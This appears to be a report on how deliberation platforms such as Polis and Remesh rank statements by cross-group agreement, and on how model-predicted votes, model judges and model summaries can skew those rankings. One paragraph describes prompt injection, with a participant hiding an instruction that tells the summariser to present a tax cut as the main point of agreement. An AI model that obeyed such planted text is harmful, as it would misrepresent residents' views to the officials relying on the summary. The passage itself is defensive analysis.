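The final outcomes are harder to compare. Only 13 percent of the model's notes reached the public, against 18 percent of the human notes. However, AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post, so their notes often arrived later and collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score under X's algorithm. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18. Some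 of those people may have learned the facts from one note before they rated another.

The field study is good evidence that a model can write short texts that people of different politics find helpful. But raters judged whether a note usefully corrected a post, which is different from agreeing to a rent cap.

### Votes that a model predicts

Predicted votes give a model its most direct influence on the score, because they are counted in the agreement rates. They are tempting to use because most of the vote matrix is usually empty and some groups vote more than others. In *virtual democracy*, the most extreme form of this idea, a system learns people's preferences, predicts what they would choose in a new case and adds up the predictions, as *Generative Social Choice* (2023) explains. Researchers have tried it for kidney exchange and for distributing donated food.

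Remesh counts predicted votes in its agreement rates. It fills every gap in the vote matrix with these predictions before it ranks any answers, as Konya and colleagues describe. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the method combines language models with latent factors, which are numbers inferred from votes, much like the viewpoint numbers in Community Notes. The language model measures how similar the answers are in meaning. If Ana has agreed with a call for cheaper buses, the method can predict that she would also agree with a call for free buses, even if few people have voted on it.

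This helps with new statements, but it also lets a statement's wording affect its score. A different language model might judge different statements to be similar and so produce a different ranking.

Predictions can make up most of an agreement rate. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, each of three trials on Remesh collected around 5,000 responses and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per response, in dialogues with 250 or more participants. The paper reproduces a results screen from the trial on vaccine information, showing eleven responses, each with 55 percent agreement overall. Each response's lowest agreement rate among the age, sex and religion groups shown was between 46 and 51 percent. A five-point error in one group could have moved a response from the bottom of those eleven to the top. The trial built its policy from the highest-scoring responses,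 where the gaps may have been wider.

#### How an error reverses two statements

Suppose a model overestimates right-wing agreement with statement B by 15 percentage points and gets everything else right.

| | Left-wing agreement | Right-wing agreement | Lowest rate | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 70% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Statement B, true rates | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
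| Statement B, with the error | 80% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Statement A should come first, but B overtakes it under both rules. An error of just over 12 points would have put B ahead under the minimum rule, and just over 4 points under the product rule. If the model had overestimated right-wing agreement with both statements by 15 points, A would have stayed ahead. The dangerous errors are therefore those that vary between statements, such as when the model misjudges how conservatives feel about one subject.

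Counting only real votes doesn't remove error either. If 20 right-wing participants vote on B, the typical chance error in their agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, which could also reverse the order. But chance error doesn't consistently favour one side and shrinks as more people vote, whereas a model that is wrong about conservatives will make the same mistake in thousands of predictions.

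#### How accurate the predictions are

In their 2023 trials, Small and colleagues gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and had it predict whether that person would agree with another statement. The model was almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it predicted a 90 percent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 percent of the time. Most of its predictions had a confidence of at least 90 percent.

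Good calibration overall can hide large errors in each group. Suppose the model gives each of 200 people an 80 percent chance of agreeing with a statement, and 95 of the 100 left-wing participants and 65 of the 100 right-wing participants agree. Since 160 of the 200 agree, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overestimates right-wing agreement by 15 points, as in the table above. Small and colleagues similarly warned that predictions may misrepresent groups whose opinions don't fit the usual ideological patterns. They proposed showing real and predicted totals side by side, with margins of error, and rejected any use of predictions in place of participants.

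The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) directly reports how accurately language models predict people's political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. LLaMA-2 was right 77 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals.

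All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Lower accuracy can weaken a group's veto even if the errors have no political direction. Suppose only 20 percent of conservatives support a plan, and a model predicts the votes of supporters and opponents with the same 65 percent accuracy. It would report 41 percent support. At 75 percent accuracy, it would report 35 percent. Such errors pull predicted support towards 50 percent, so when most of a group opposes a plan, a less accurate model makes that opposition look weaker.

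The thesis also gives the best argument for predicted votes. A random 5 percent of the volunteers reproduced the whole sample's preferences with an R² of only about 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised the R² to about 0.75. That is a large gain for a small survey, but it applies to the sample as a whole, and cross-group ranking needs accurate agreement rates within each group. Some models also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, in some cases giving the same answer less than 70 percent of the time.

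These models are now old, but newer ones also do badly when given only a person's demographic profile. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked the models eight policy questions from national surveys. Their answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average.

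For cross-group ranking, the differences between groups matter more than the averages. In 110 comparisons, the survey showed one group supporting a position more than another. GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and found no difference in 10. The fictional people were also far too alike. On the original questionnaires, two fictional people with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with only 4 to 8 percent of the time for two survey respondents matched in the same way.

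These results suggest that a prediction from demographics alone shouldn't count towards any group's agreement. They don't show that Remesh's predictions are equally poor, because a person's past votes are much better evidence than their age and region. But even detailed records may not be enough to predict opinions. Jang and colleagues also built model agents from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors, and the agents failed to reproduce the panel's starting opinions.

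Few studies check how predicted votes affect the ranking. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared selection methods using Remesh's vote matrices, in which predictions fill in the missing votes, then repeated the comparison on data in which every participant had voted on every statement. The second dataset lacked participants' political leanings, so the repeat comparison left out the bridging method.

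A convener can run a partial check on any dataset by hiding a tenth of the real votes, predicting them, and measuring the error separately for each group and, where there are enough votes, each statement. If the error is larger than the gap between two statements' scores, the predictions can't reliably rank them. It would be better to use the predictions to decide whom to ask next, and to let real votes decide the close cases. The model would still have some influence over which statements each person sees, but not over how they vote.

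### The Habermas Machine and the proportional veto core

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses models both to write statements and to predict votes. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners, which the members then rank themselves.

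People therefore make the final choice, but only after predicted rankings have eliminated 60 of the 64 drafts. If the model mispredicts how one side of the group would rank the drafts, the members may never see the ones that side would have preferred.

Both rounds of voting use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and follows majority preferences. Chooi and colleagues object that it lets a slim majority override a minority. If a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins if slightly more than half of the voters prefer it.

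They propose the proportional veto core instead, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every set of voters a right to block statements in proportion to its size. A set of voters T can block statement X if there is a set of statements S that all of them prefer to X, and

share of all statements in S > 1 − (share of all voters in T)

The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no set of voters can block. For example, 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the other statements to it. Unlike the Polis score, the core protects any set of voters who share a view, even if no algorithm has identified them as a group.

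Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement falls short by adding a margin, ε, to the right-hand side and finding the smallest margin, ideally zero, at which no set of voters can block the statement. If those 30 percent all prefer 80 percent of the statements to X, and no other set of voters requires a larger margin, the margin is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

One way to find a good statement is to pick a voter at random, delete the statement they like least, and repeat until one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this works with a sample of statements and voters whose size doesn't depend on the population. By their formula, though, it takes a sample of about 10,800 statements to be 95 percent sure of a margin no larger than 0.10.

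Their experiment used far fewer. GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote one statement for each of them on topics such as abortion, healthcare and policing. Each method was given 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements and picked a statement. The researchers then calculated that statement's margin using all 100. The table gives the margins for abortion and the average across the six topics.

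| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| A veto-based voting rule | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| GPT, from the statements alone | 0.0038 | 0.0073 |
| GPT, from the statements and voters' rankings | 0.0143 | 0.0148 |
| At random | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Most first-choice votes | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

The GPT model beat the Schulze method on abortion but did worse on the other five topics. Giving it the voters' rankings made its choices worse on average, so showing votes to a model judge can't replace counting them. When it could choose from all 100 statements instead of 20, its average margin improved to 0.0042, slightly better than the Schulze method's. Picking the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking at random (last row), so counting votes isn't enough by itself either.

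The veto-based rule had an advantage because it is designed to find statements in the proportional veto core, and the researchers scored every method by that standard. The experiment also didn't include the Polis score or the minimum rule.

In a test that bears more directly on political slant, Chooi and colleagues had GPT read 20 existing consensus statements and write a new one, first for all-progressive electorates and then for all-conservative ones. Across the six topics, its statements had an average margin of 0.012 with progressive voters and 0.061 with conservative voters. On abortion, the margins were 0.010 and 0.231. The veto-based rule's margin stayed below 0.002 on every topic with both electorates.

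The prompt asked for a "reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives", which doesn't suit an electorate made up only of conservatives. But the same prompt did much less harm with progressive electorates. The most likely explanation is that the model's idea of the middle is closer to progressive views than to conservative ones, at least on abortion. Giving the model the voters' rankings or descriptions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

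A model played all of these voters, so its conservatives may be caricatures. Simulated groups are also less varied than real ones. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found that groups of model agents started with about a third of the diversity of human citizens' assemblies. The voters' own statements were probably mild too, because the prompt told the model to look for common ground when it wrote them. The voting rules came out in the same order on four collections of real preference data, including rankings from the Habermas Machine's participants, but those tests had no model judges.

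The effect of the veto also depends on who writes the statements. Thirty percent of the voters can block roughly the 30 statements out of 100 that they like least, whatever the list contains. If 50 of the 100 are left-wing, a united right-wing minority of that size can reduce them to about 20. If a slanted model has written 80 left-wing statements, about 50 will remain.

### Summaries of a ranked list

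A model that summarizes a finished ranking can't change the order, but it can change what a busy reader learns from the ranking. In one of the 2023 Polis trials, Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader can't tell from that summary whether the group opposed more treatment, opposed harsher sentences or denied that there was a crisis.

Model-written accounts may also represent some parties better than others. In a separate part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built model agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament and had the agents in each party agree on a joint statement about laws facing a popular vote. The statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, but mainly for parties of the left and centre. The experiment didn't predict anyone's vote, so it isn't evidence about the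 accuracy figures from Brazil, but it is a reason to check a summary separately for each side.

Participants can also try to manipulate a model that reads their statements. The thesis tests prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the model in an ordinary-looking contribution. For example, a resident could submit a statement instructing the summariser to describe a tax cut as the main point of agreement. The instruction would not affect a formula that only counts votes.

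Small and colleagues suggest showing summaries to the participants so they can correct them. They also had Claude rate how well a summary represented each statement, so that a human editor could look at the worst cases first. But a model that rates its own summary may miss the same opinions twice, so a convener should use a different model or a person for the check.

### Three processes that combine votes with other decisions

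In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the process in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis to submit statements and vote on them, and the organisers used group-informed consensus to find the statements with support in every opinion group. They then trained a model to follow the resulting principles.

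No language model affected the scores, so the argument from the four premises largely holds for the ranking. The organisers had more influence. They wrote the first statements, moderated the rest, set the cut-off, merged similar ideas and rewrote the remaining statements as training instructions. A statement that the AI should not do something became an instruction to choose the response that did it least. Participants voted on the original statements, so the final wording never had to win support in each group.

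*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a process from the same year that relied much more on a model. Predicted votes completed the matrix, and the minimum rule picked the responses with the widest support. GPT-4 then turned those responses into policy clauses, found the response most closely related to each clause and estimated how well it justified the clause. The team ranked the clauses by that estimate, so their order depended on a model's judgment even though the process had begun with votes. The team then chose some of the clauses for a first draft, which experts and a second group of participants helped to revise.

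Unlike the process that Huang and colleagues describe, this one ended with a vote on the text itself. About 1,000 people in each trial voted on every clause and on the policy as a whole. Overall support was between 75 and 81 percent, and support in the least supportive demographic group in each trial was between 70 and 75 percent. A final vote is a strong check on clauses that one side would reject, but it can't restore a popular idea that GPT-4 left out or ranked too low, because nobody had the chance to vote for it.

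Jigsaw's Sensemaking tools, which Bowling Green used in 2025, use Gemini to sort statements into topics. Replacing Gemini with another model would leave each statement's vote totals unchanged but could change its topic. A statement on student housing that ranks twentieth in support under "Housing" could rank first if the new model put it under "Education", and a council member who reads only the top of each topic would then see a different set of statements. To measure this effect, a convener could sort the same statements with two models and count how many of the leading statements appear in both versions.

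## Whether the ranking favours bland statements

Even if residents' votes keep a model's lean out of a ranking, the top statements can still be unhelpful. People on opposite sides of an argument can easily agree on things that commit them to very little, so a score that rewards agreement across groups may also favour bland statements. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), who support ranking by diverse approval, warned in *Bridging Systems* that it might "incentivize shallow content". One of their examples was puppy videos, which could win approval from all sides without improving political debate.

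### Four things that "bland" can mean

Several kinds of bland statement could rank highly in a housing consultation because people across opinion groups agree with them. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | Why both sides can agree |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The council should do more about housing | Each side reads its own policy into it |
| Truism | Every family needs a safe place to live | Almost nobody believes the opposite |
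| Low-stakes proposal | Put the housing office's phone number on the council's home page | It costs little and nobody loses by it |
| Moderate but specific proposal | Let each homeowner rent out one garden flat after a safety inspection | Each side gets part of what it wants |

The garden-flat proposal commits its supporters to accepting new neighbours and a system of inspections, and it is specific enough for the council to start drafting the rule now, so it isn't bland in the sense used here. A ranking that favours proposals like this may lean towards the political centre, but that is a different fault from favouring empty statements. An official who deleted everything "bland" without making this distinction could discard some of the most useful results.

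The other three do different kinds of harm. Vague wording hides a disagreement, so a council that builds homes because everyone wanted it to "do more" may find that half of those people wanted fewer planning rules. A truism wastes a place on the list. Putting the phone number on the home page is worth doing, and the proposal becomes a problem only if a dozen like it push the argument about rents off the first page of the list.

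A statement can have wide support without being bland. Both groups in vTaiwan's Uber consultation wanted compulsory liability insurance, which someone has to pay for, and the sidewalks and safer crossings that did well in Bowling Green would also cost money.

### How a truism can beat a plan

Suppose a town's residents form two opinion groups of equal size and vote on a truism and a concrete plan.

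| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Product of the rates | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truism | 95% | 92% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Concrete plan | 75% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Most councils would welcome a plan with at least 70 percent support on both sides, but the truism ranks well above it under both rules. Neither formula accounts for how much people commit to when they agree with a statement, so agreeing that families need homes counts as much as agreeing to pay for them.

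Averaging over many splits doesn't solve the problem. Pairwise disagreement, one of the scores that works this way, multiplies the average disagreement among a statement's supporters by the square of its approval rate. Overall approval is 93.5 percent for the truism and 72.5 percent for the plan, and the squares are again 0.87 and 0.53. For the two statements to score equally, the plan's supporters would have to disagree with one another about 1.66 times as much as the truism's supporters do. That would be difficult, because nearly the whole town supports the truism, so its supporters are already about as divided as the town itself. The harmonic version of the score lowers the required ratio to about 1.29.

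Vague wording could raise a statement's score in another way. Suppose 80 percent of the left and 30 percent of the right want the council to build homes, while 30 percent of the left and 80 percent of the right want it to relax planning rules. Each policy scores 0.24 under the product rule. If 85 percent of each side agrees that the council should "do more about housing", that statement scores 0.72, even though the two sides don't agree on what the council should do.

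All of this assumes that people agree with bland statements at such high rates, which only actual votes can confirm. People might instead pass on a statement that seems pointless, or reject one because they suspect the motive behind it.

### Agreement is common on Polis

Most Polis statements get more agreement than disagreement. In the 119 consultations that Gelauff examined, this was true of 81.7 percent of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author. A majority in favour therefore means little by itself.

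The lottery shows popular statements more often, which could explain part of the result, but it is probably not the main cause. If it were, the share should be much higher among statements with many such votes. It rose only from 80.2 percent among statements with at least one to 83.6 percent among those with at least fifty.

Who wrote the statement makes a bigger difference. Among statements with at least seven votes from other people, 84.2 percent of those by participants won majority agreement, compared with 70.1 percent of those that conveners wrote before voting opened. Disagreements made up 17.0 percent of the votes on participants' statements and 29.4 percent of the votes on the conveners' opening statements. Conveners may include more statements they expect to divide people, or participants may see a run of agreeable statements and write their own in the same style. Gelauff can't tell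 which explanation is right.

In these figures, four in five statements have more supporters than opponents, so a good but contested plan has to compete for a high rank with many statements that hardly anyone minds. The figures don't show what those statements contain, since Gelauff counted votes and did not rate the texts. The overall totals could also hide opposition from a small group.

### Testing whether vagueness wins votes

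*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, contains the most direct test of vague wording. Their stated hypothesis was that ambiguity would help a statement win support across groups by postponing the argument about details. This hypothesis was unfavourable to the ranking method, though a reader might suspect the team of wanting to defend it because Thorburn also co-wrote *Bridging Systems*.

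Their measure, called DELTA, treats a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in concrete cases. Raters look at a statement and a case, which for a Polis statement is a possible government policy. They answer two yes-or-no questions: whether the policy fits the statement and whether it conflicts with it. A rater's judgement is 1 if the policy only fits, 0 if it only conflicts, and one half if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. If m is the average judgement of all the raters, then

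disagreement on one case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

A statement's ambiguity is the average of this figure over all the cases. If 27 of 30 raters think a policy fits and three think it conflicts, m is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.36. The disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 when the raters split evenly. It is also 1 when all 30 give a judgement of one half, because then nobody can tell what the statement implies.

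DELTA measures disputes about meaning, so an unpopular statement can still be clear. One of the team's examples is a rule that raises the state pension age from 66 to 68 for everyone, with no exceptions. Even people who hate the rule know what it means. Another example requires new commercial developments to reach net-zero carbon emissions on completion. This is less precise than it sounds, because a developer could buy carbon offsets from a forest abroad and claim to have complied.

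Asking people about hundreds of statements and dozens of cases would be expensive, so the team used language models. GPT-5 wrote the cases and described 30 imaginary raters with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions as each rater.

They applied this to four Polis consultations. One was vTaiwan's on Uber. Austria's national citizens' assembly on climate held the other three in 2022 to get wider public feedback on its draft recommendations. Polis had found two opinion groups in each consultation. They measured cross-group support by the minimum rule and, in the main analysis, kept only statements on which at least 20 percent of each group had voted.

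| Consultation | Statements kept | Size of the two groups | Link between ambiguity and cross-group support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan | 63 | 410 and 398 | None found |
| Austria: production and consumption | 126 | 540 and 134 | None found |
| Austria: housing | 91 | 335 and 705 | No stable link |
| Austria: energy | 133 | 206 and 984 | Negative |

The researchers repeated the analysis with minimums other than 20 percent, from none up to 90 percent. They found no stable positive link between ambiguity and support from both groups in any of the four consultations. In the energy consultation, clearer statements tended to have more support from both groups whichever minimum they used. The rank correlation was weak, between −0.14 and −0.30 where it was statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. They think an ambiguous statement may reassure neither side, because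 neither can tell what would follow from it.

Their agreement rates also leave out passes, while Polis's published formula counts passes against a statement. If people pass more often when a statement is unclear, vague statements would do worse under the Polis score than they did in this test.

#### Weaker agreement with vaguer statements

The team also looked at group statements that the Habermas Machine had drafted. Small groups in Britain had rated these statements in 2023 on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each question, the team took the groups that had started out divided and ranked their winning statements by ambiguity.

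As statements became more ambiguous, the share of people who strongly agreed fell considerably. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral grew by about as much. Disagreement changed little, so vaguer statements weakened support without winning over opponents.

A Polis vote would not show much of that loss, because someone who moves from strong to slight agreement still counts as one agreement. So a vague statement may lose no rank and still have weaker support than its score suggests. A convener could check by asking a sample of participants how strongly they support the leading statements.

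#### What the test could have missed

The imaginary raters are the weakest part of the evidence. To check them, the researchers wrote 20 campus speech policies, ranging from a close copy of the legal test for incitement to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". Thirty people, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied each policy to 20 real controversies. The rank correlation between the human and model-based ambiguity scores was 0.48, a moderate result from one subject in one country. The researchers deliberately made some policies very clear and others very vague, so the scores may be less accurate for ordinary Polis statements, which could differ less in clarity.

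Noisy scores make any real link look smaller. If human-judged ambiguity had a correlation of +0.3 with cross-group support, the model-based scores would show a correlation of only about +0.14 (0.3 times 0.48), assuming their errors were unrelated to support. With 63 statements, chance can easily produce correlations as large as 0.25 in either direction. The study is good evidence that vagueness is not the main reason statements reach the top of a Polis ranking, but it could have missed a modest advantage for vague statements.

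Translation may have added further noise, since GPT-5 translated every statement into English before scoring. The imaginary raters could also be poorly matched to the statements. For example, one rater who judged British statements about prisons was a Michigan homeowner with views on county property tax.

A more basic limit is that DELTA measures only vagueness, and a statement can also be bland because it is trivial. "Put the housing office's phone number on the council's home page" would score close to zero because everyone knows what it means. If many clear but trivial proposals win support from both groups, they lower the correlation, and the ranking appears not to reward vagueness even though bland statements fill the top of the list. The test also covers the whole list, while officials may read only the top ten statements.

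A convener could test this by mixing the 20 highest-ranked statements with 20 others chosen at random and asking a few residents from each opinion group to sort them into the four kinds without seeing the votes. If vague statements, truisms and trivial proposals are much more common among the top 20, the ranking favours them in that consultation.

### Three different winners in Seattle

The choice of score can decide whether a vague statement ranks first. Blair and colleagues showed this incidentally when they applied three scores to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The conversation had 54 statements and 339 voters, who cast 15.7 percent of the possible votes.

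| Score | What the top statement claims | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Polis score | Customers will have to pay more, and may start going out less | 59% |
| Minimum rule, averaged over many splits | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Pairwise disagreement | "Something needs to be done" about income inequality, and this is an imperfect start | 72% |

The winner under pairwise disagreement is the vaguest of the three. It does commit its supporters to accepting the wage rise as a start, but "something" leaves open what should come next. The square of the approval rate helps explain why it won. Its 72 percent approval gives a square of 0.52, against 0.40 for the livable-wage statement, whose supporters would have to disagree with one another 1.3 times as much as the winner's supporters do to make up the difference.

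A statement can avoid being a platitude and still give a council little to act on. The Polis score put a more definite statement first, but that statement only predicts higher prices and expresses worry about them, without asking for anything. The livable-wage statement takes a firm position, but people could still disagree about what wage is livable. None of the three statements gives a figure, a starting date or an exemption for small firms.

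One conversation can't show that pairwise disagreement generally favours vague statements. The average statement here had only about 53 votes, so the gap between 72 and 63 percent could be chance. Blair and colleagues didn't rate the statements for vagueness, and they formed the groups for the Polis score with their own version of Polis's method. The comparison is more useful as a reason to read the leading statements under more than one score before choosing which score to use.

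### Writing statements to please the score

Even if a ranking doesn't favour bland statements among those that people submit, it could lead people to write blander ones. *Bridging Systems* raises the question of what "bridging-bait", the equivalent of clickbait, would look like. An experiment with students provides limited evidence on this question.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 44 university students draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether firms should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. GPT-4.1 used interviews with 90 people to predict how strongly each of them would support a draft. Students could revise their drafts and see the new prediction as often as they liked, and those with the most support earned a $50 bonus. Some students could also listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only how support was distributed.

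Both groups of students raised average predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. In interviews afterwards, students who hadn't heard the reasons said they did this partly by obscuring what they meant. One described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student who had heard the reasons also concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Another added a subsidy for small businesses to a draft and found that this didn't change the predictions.

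The drafts are weaker evidence of vagueness than these remarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each draft for specificity on a scale from 0 (no clear position) to 3 (several connected details, such as amounts or conditions). Drafts averaged 1.68 for students who could hear the reasons and 1.57 for those who couldn't, a difference that chance could explain. The first group's drafts scored higher for overall quality mainly because they acknowledged opposing views more often. The experiment shows that a well-supported text can be of lower quality, but not that vagueness produced the support.

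The subject affected specificity much more. On a 100-point scale, the specificity of drafts on the minimum wage averaged 68 among students who heard the reasons and 62 among the others. For drafts on hiring, the averages were 44 and 42. A question about a wage is practically a request for a number, though the students also knew more about that subject. Conveners who want concrete statements could therefore ask a narrower question. Bowling Green's question about the next 25 years let residents answer as generally as they liked.

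Polis participants have less reason to write for the score than these students did, because they earn no bonus and can't test a draft before submitting it. Party staff or campaigners could still try out several wordings. The students' scores also came from a model's predictions, and smooth wording may win predicted votes more easily than real ones. That might explain why vagueness seemed to help in the students' experience but not in the four Polis consultations. If so, a platform that counts predicted votes would be more likely to favour bland statements than one that counts only real votes.

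### Giving less weight to platitudes

The remedy that Blair and colleagues suggest, giving less weight to splits over platitudes, would do little to move a truism off the top of the ranking. A truism's score comes from the splits that other statements create, and those keep their full weight. The remedy would stop trivial statements from influencing how other statements rank. Under pairwise disagreement, however, a statement that nearly everyone supports already has little effect on other statements' scores, so reducing its weight would change almost nothing.

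To push the truism down, a convener would have to discount its own score:

adjusted score = cross-group score × substance rating

If the rating runs from 0 to 1 and the concrete plan from the earlier example gets a 1, the plan moves above the truism when the truism is rated below about 0.60. That seems sensible, but the order now depends on whoever gives the ratings.

A slanted model could distort the ranking in this way without anyone noticing. For example, two rival plans, one to cap rents and one to relax planning rules, might each score 0.53 on votes. If the model rates the first 0.9 for substance and the second 0.7, perhaps because it recognises the details of one policy more readily, the adjusted scores are 0.48 and 0.37. The planning proposal now ranks below the rent cap despite identical votes, and even below another rent proposal that scores 0.42 on votes and is also rated 0.9.

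Models may also be poor at recognising which statements are empty. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to rate the campus policies for ambiguity directly, without working through cases. The ratings were only weakly related to the disputes that arose among people. The team also built a set of policies designed to mislead the models, in which vague-sounding rules had clear consequences and precise-sounding ones did not. The direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. This result shows how badly such ratings can fail, but not how often they do. The team also tried telling the models to imagine concrete disputes before rating, but this didn't help.

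A narrower question may work better, because it is plausible that a model can identify whether a text names an amount or a date much more reliably than it can judge whether people will argue over its meaning. Ravi and colleagues found that Claude's specificity scores agreed closely with those of two people (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, the comparison covered only 12 statements, and the two people had already refined the instructions on those same statements.

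Rewarding visible detail also has drawbacks. A resident who writes "my street floods every spring" tells the council something it needs to know without naming a measure or a budget, but a lobbyist's statement with three figures in it would rate higher. Anyone who knew about the rule could also raise a platitude's rating by adding a number to it.

For most consultations, people could do this job without a model. Even if residents submitted thousands of statements, only those near the top of the ranking need checking, and reading 50 at half a minute each takes 25 minutes. A few participants from each opinion group could mark the ones they consider vague, obvious or trivial. The convener could print those marks beside the statements without changing their order, so readers can skip the platitudes and still see how everyone voted.

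A convener can also use votes to expose a vague statement while a consultation is open. When "The council should do more about housing" reaches the top, the convener can add two concrete versions for people to vote on, one about building homes and one about planning rules. In the example above, the general statement would keep its score of 0.72 and each of the concrete ones would get 0.24. Readers could then see that the two groups agreed there was a problem but disagreed about what to do.

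## Whether the ranking favours centrist positions

The proposal to let homeowners rent out a garden flat was specific but also lay between what the two sides wanted. A list of such proposals would give a council plenty to act on, yet it might leave out every bolder plan. Being centrist is different from having cross-group support. A centrist statement takes a position between those of the main opposing sides, while a statement with cross-group support has supporters on several sides, whatever position it takes. Votes record only support, so the ranking favours centrist statements only when the middle is where opposing sides can agree.

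### When every opinion lies on one line

Suppose a town's opinions on housing lie on a single line, with one group at −1 and another of equal size at +1. Residents agree with any statement within 1.2 of their own position. The left-hand group agrees with everything from −2.2 to 0.2, and the right-hand group with everything from −0.2 to 2.2. The ranges overlap only between −0.2 and 0.2, so statements there score 1 under both the product and the minimum rule, and all others score 0.

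Members of a real group don't all hold the same view. If the left-hand group is spread evenly from −1.5 to −0.5 and the right-hand group from 0.5 to 1.5, scores fall gradually with distance from the middle.

| Position of the statement | Left-hand group | Right-hand group | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| −0.2 | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
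| −0.6 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A plain count of agreements would rank every position from −0.3 to 0.3 equally, since 70 percent of the town agrees with each. The exact middle ranks highest within that range because of the scoring.

This middle is the midpoint between the groups, which may be far from the centre of public opinion. Suppose 90 percent of residents belong to the left-hand group. The scores in the table don't change, because they depend on the rates of agreement within groups and not on group sizes, so the statement at 0 still comes first. But 93 percent of the town now agrees with the statement at −0.4, compared with 70 percent for the one at 0. If only left-wing residents take part and Polis divides them into factions at −2 and −1, the winning position will be around −1.5, well to the left of the country as a whole.

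Political scientists apply models of this kind to real ballots. *Spatial Approval Voting* (Laslier, 2017) shows that principal component analysis, the method behind the Polis map, can recover candidates' relative positions from ballots on which people approve of as many candidates as they like. The model is therefore a reasonable first guess about how people vote, but it fails in at least two situations that matter for the ranking.

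### A second issue, and a middle that disagrees

Suppose the same town also has to decide whether the police may use facial recognition. On this issue, −1.5 means using it anywhere, 0 means using it only with a judge's permission, and +1.5 means a ban. In each housing group, 80 percent of people are at +1.5 and 20 percent at −1.5, so opinion on facial recognition doesn't depend on housing group. Residents still accept only statements within 1.2 of their own position.

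The ban has 80 percent support in both housing groups, so it scores 0.64 under the product rule. The compromise, at 0 on the scale, is too far from everyone's position and scores zero. On this issue, cross-group ranking places a position at one end of the scale above the one in the middle.

The result changes if the groups divide over facial recognition instead. The ban has full support in one group and none in the other, so it scores 0. A one-sided housing demand at −1, which everyone on the left accepts and everyone on the right rejects, now has 50 percent support in each group and scores 0.25. It would rank above the ban and look more like common ground, even though half the town rejects it.

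In the other situation, the left and right like a proposal and the middle rejects it. For example, 200 residents might be split into 80 on the left, 40 in the middle and 80 on the right. The left wants to end a stadium subsidy because it enriches the owner, and the right wants to end it because it wastes taxes. The middle wants to keep it because they think the stadium brings in business.

| Proposal | Left | Middle | Right | Product with two groups | Product with three groups |
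|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the subsidy | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Halve the subsidy | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

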